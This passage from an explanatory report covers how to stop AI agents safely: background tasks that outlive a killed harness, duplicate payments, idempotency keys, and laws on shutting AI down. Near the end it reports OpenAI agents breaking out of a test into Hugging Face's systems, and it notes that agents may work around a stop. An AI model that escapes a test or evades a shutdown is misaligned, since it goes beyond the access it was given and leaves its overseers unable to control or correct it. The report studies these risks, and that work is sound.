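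Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an optional extension for long jobs, which lets a server answer a call with a task ID instead of a result. The job then runs in the background, and the harness checks its status every few seconds. A dropped connection doesn't cancel the job, because the extension is designed partly to let jobs survive dropped connections.

| What the agent was waiting for | What reaches the server when the harness dies | What happens to the work |
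|---|---|---|
| An ordinary call over the web | The connection closes, which counts as a cancellation | The server should stop, if it still can |
| An ordinary call to a tool server on the same machine | No cancellation notice, though the server may see its input close | It may run to the end, unless the kill also ends the server |
| A background task | Nothing | It carries on |

A software test that keeps running after the agent is killed does no harm and may save an hour's work. But if the job is emailing 10,000 customers, killing the agent stops only the program that was watching the job. To stop the emails, somebody has to send a separate request to cancel the task. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge that request but not to stop the work, so the task can still finish normally after the acknowledgment.

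Three details of the task rules matter after a kill.

- The server chooses the task ID. It must save the task before it replies, so the task certainly exists by then, but a kill before the harness saves the reply leaves a running job whose ID nobody has. The extension's three methods get, update and cancel a task by its ID, and none of them lists the tasks. If the harness could choose the ID and save it first, as with the hotel reference TRIP-7, the clean-up program would always have it.

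- A task has a lifetime, which is one minute in the specification's first example and an hour in another. After that, the server may mark the task as failed and delete it. The rule covers the record of the task and doesn't oblige the server to end the work behind it. "Failed" therefore doesn't prove that no emails went out, and an operator who looks on Monday may find no task at all.

- A client may delete everything it knows about a task as soon as it has asked to cancel. That is reasonable for a progress bar. A clean-up program should instead keep the ID and go on asking until the task has finished, failed or stopped, and then check how many customers got the email.

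### Who pays and who gains

Service owners could fix the hardest problems, but most of the benefit would go to other people. Suppose 5,000 companies let agents send invoices through the mail service, and each loses 200 dollars a year to duplicates and the time spent checking for them, for a total of a million dollars a year. If the service's owner spent 300,000 dollars to build keys, the savings would exceed that in under four months, but they would go to the 5,000 companies.

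The owner could charge each of the 5,000 companies 60 dollars to cover the cost. This is difficult in practice because few buyers ask what a mail service does when an agent is killed mid-request, so offering idempotency keys attracts few customers. The client who pays an invoice twice isn't a customer of the mail service. If the companies each build their own workaround for 1,000 dollars, they spend 5 million dollars in total, and the workarounds still fail when a request is late.

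Payment companies are an exception, probably because they also have to deal with the refunds, disputes and angry calls that follow a double charge. Stripe, Shopify and Chargebee all support idempotency keys for payments. Holds and undo are also different, because customers already pay for them. A hotel that allows free cancellation risks an empty room, so it charges more for a flexible rate, and the deployer can decide whether the protection is worth the price. Idempotency keys have no similar price, because a customer can't buy them from a service that hasn't built them.

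At the time of Model Context Protocol's review in March, no client showed the protocol's hints in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them, so tool authors gained little by setting them. Client makers in turn had little reason to display hints that many servers omit. Developers of autonomous agents found confirmations a nuisance and relied on sandboxes, while large companies wanted far more detail than the four hints provide. The nearest thing to the hints in wide use was a read-only mode for GitHub's tools, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

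A popular harness could give tool authors a reason to support idempotency keys by running a tool unattended only if it is safe to repeat. Authors would also have a reason to claim support falsely, since the claim would save their users a prompt. The harness maker would therefore have to test the claims, but a test costs little compared with a month of duplicate payments. A large deployer can create the same incentive through its contracts by requiring keys, a stated maximum delay for late requests, and a test account on which it can try a hard kill.

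### Adapters or better services

A deployer that can't wait for service owners can put the protection in adapters. This lets the deployer start this week, cover services whose owners will never change them, and apply one policy to all its tools. An adapter can also hold an email until the task commits, which the mail service can't do because it has no information about the task. Similarly, when a trip includes a flight and a hotel, neither company sees both bookings, so the harness has to put them in a safe order.

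But adapters protect only the calls that pass through them, and an agent with a browser can bypass them by buying the flight on the airline's website. Each harness also needs its own set of adapters, so builders repeat the same work and make different mistakes. Above all, an adapter can't detect a request stuck in a queue inside the service, and as Li found with LIMBO, the outcome in the hardest cases depends on the service's own contract.

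A company can partly solve the problem with a gateway, a program that holds the only password for the mail service and passes on every agent's requests. The gateway can recognise a key even if the mail service can't, so two agents that try to send the same invoice produce only one request. If the gateway dies after passing on a request, however, it has the same problem as the killed harness. The gateway reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because it crashes less often than a harness and operators have no reason to kill it.

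The case for changing the services is therefore strongest where a duplicate or late request is harmful and hard to reverse, as with payments, orders, and messages to the public. Changing a service once protects every harness that uses it, including those whose makers never thought about kills, as well as people who click a button twice. For a private calendar or a test server, an adapter that checks before it repeats a request is enough. Where a payment provider offers no idempotency keys, the deployer should choose another provider or have a person approve each payment, because the harness alone cannot rule out duplicate payments.

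### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a harmless stop. A person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". The duty isn't yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to a National Law Review report from that month. The duty will cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or lending, so most agents that book trips or send invoices will fall outside it.

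The Act doesn't define "safe state." It could mean only that the system's own processes have stopped, or it could also cover what the system has left behind on other people's computers. Under the broader reading, a plain kill button would not be enough for any agent that can leave two subscriptions running. That reading fits the Act's purpose better, but it would hold the maker of the AI system responsible for a billing service it doesn't run. The maker could comply by connecting the agent only to services that offer idempotency keys and cancellation, which would give service owners a commercial reason to offer them that they now lack.

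Perez (2026), a law professor, finds the same division of control in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how legal systems halt dangerous technology. He argues that a switch is not enough, and that the law must also settle who may use it, what evidence justifies using it, and whose knowledge counts. He ranks AI agents as harder to stop than escalators, chemical plants or railways, because a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere and the agent may work around the stop.

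Two events from the summer of 2026 show that one party can stop an agent and leave another to clean up. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. For a deployer, losing the model mid-task is much like a kill, except that the harness is still running and can clean up if it doesn't need the model to do so. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped them without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. Until then, OpenAI had the fullest records of what the agents had done but didn't know that it had anything to clean up.

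Perez surveyed 40 laws, policies and company frameworks from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain a binding duty about stopping, and none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume. All three gaps matter after a kill. For example, an immediate undo can destroy evidence, and a premature restart can repeat a payment. The EU's Act requires deployers to suspend a system they have reason to think is dangerous, but sets no conditions for switching it back on.

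He also had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database of harm caused by AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Incidents with agents and physical machines mostly lacked the technical means to stop them, while harms such as fraud and deepfakes mostly lacked clear authority to do so. The database collects reports of harm, so it probably misses many agents that somebody stopped in time. The figures also cover only whether a system stopped, so a stop that left a customer with two plans would count as a success.

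As of early October 2026, the US Congress had enacted no law on stopping AI systems, though members had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. The terms "kill switch" and "full shutdown" suggest the ability to stop a system, but the system also has to be built so that stopping it does no harm. Rules in older industries go further. In a chemical plant, a sudden stop can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so the law requires operators to shut down safely.

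Perez proposes something similar in two layers. The first would require companies to keep a working way to stop an agent at every point where that is possible. It would also let a public authority order an emergency stop of the underlying computers and networks, and give supervisors access to the evidence. The second covers stops that fail or come too late, with back-up channels and measures to contain and repair the harm. Clean-up after a kill belongs in the second layer, which needs service owners as well as AI companies to cooperate.

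The Singapore Consensus of 2026, a statement on AI safety, assigns the repair more directly, making whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs responsible for reverting the agent's effects. This has the advantage of naming a single party that is still there after the kill. That party can do this for files and rented servers, but it can't revert a bank transfer or an invoice that a client has already seen. To meet the duty, it would have to refuse calls like these, hold them for approval, or allow them only through a service that has agreed in advance to reverse them.
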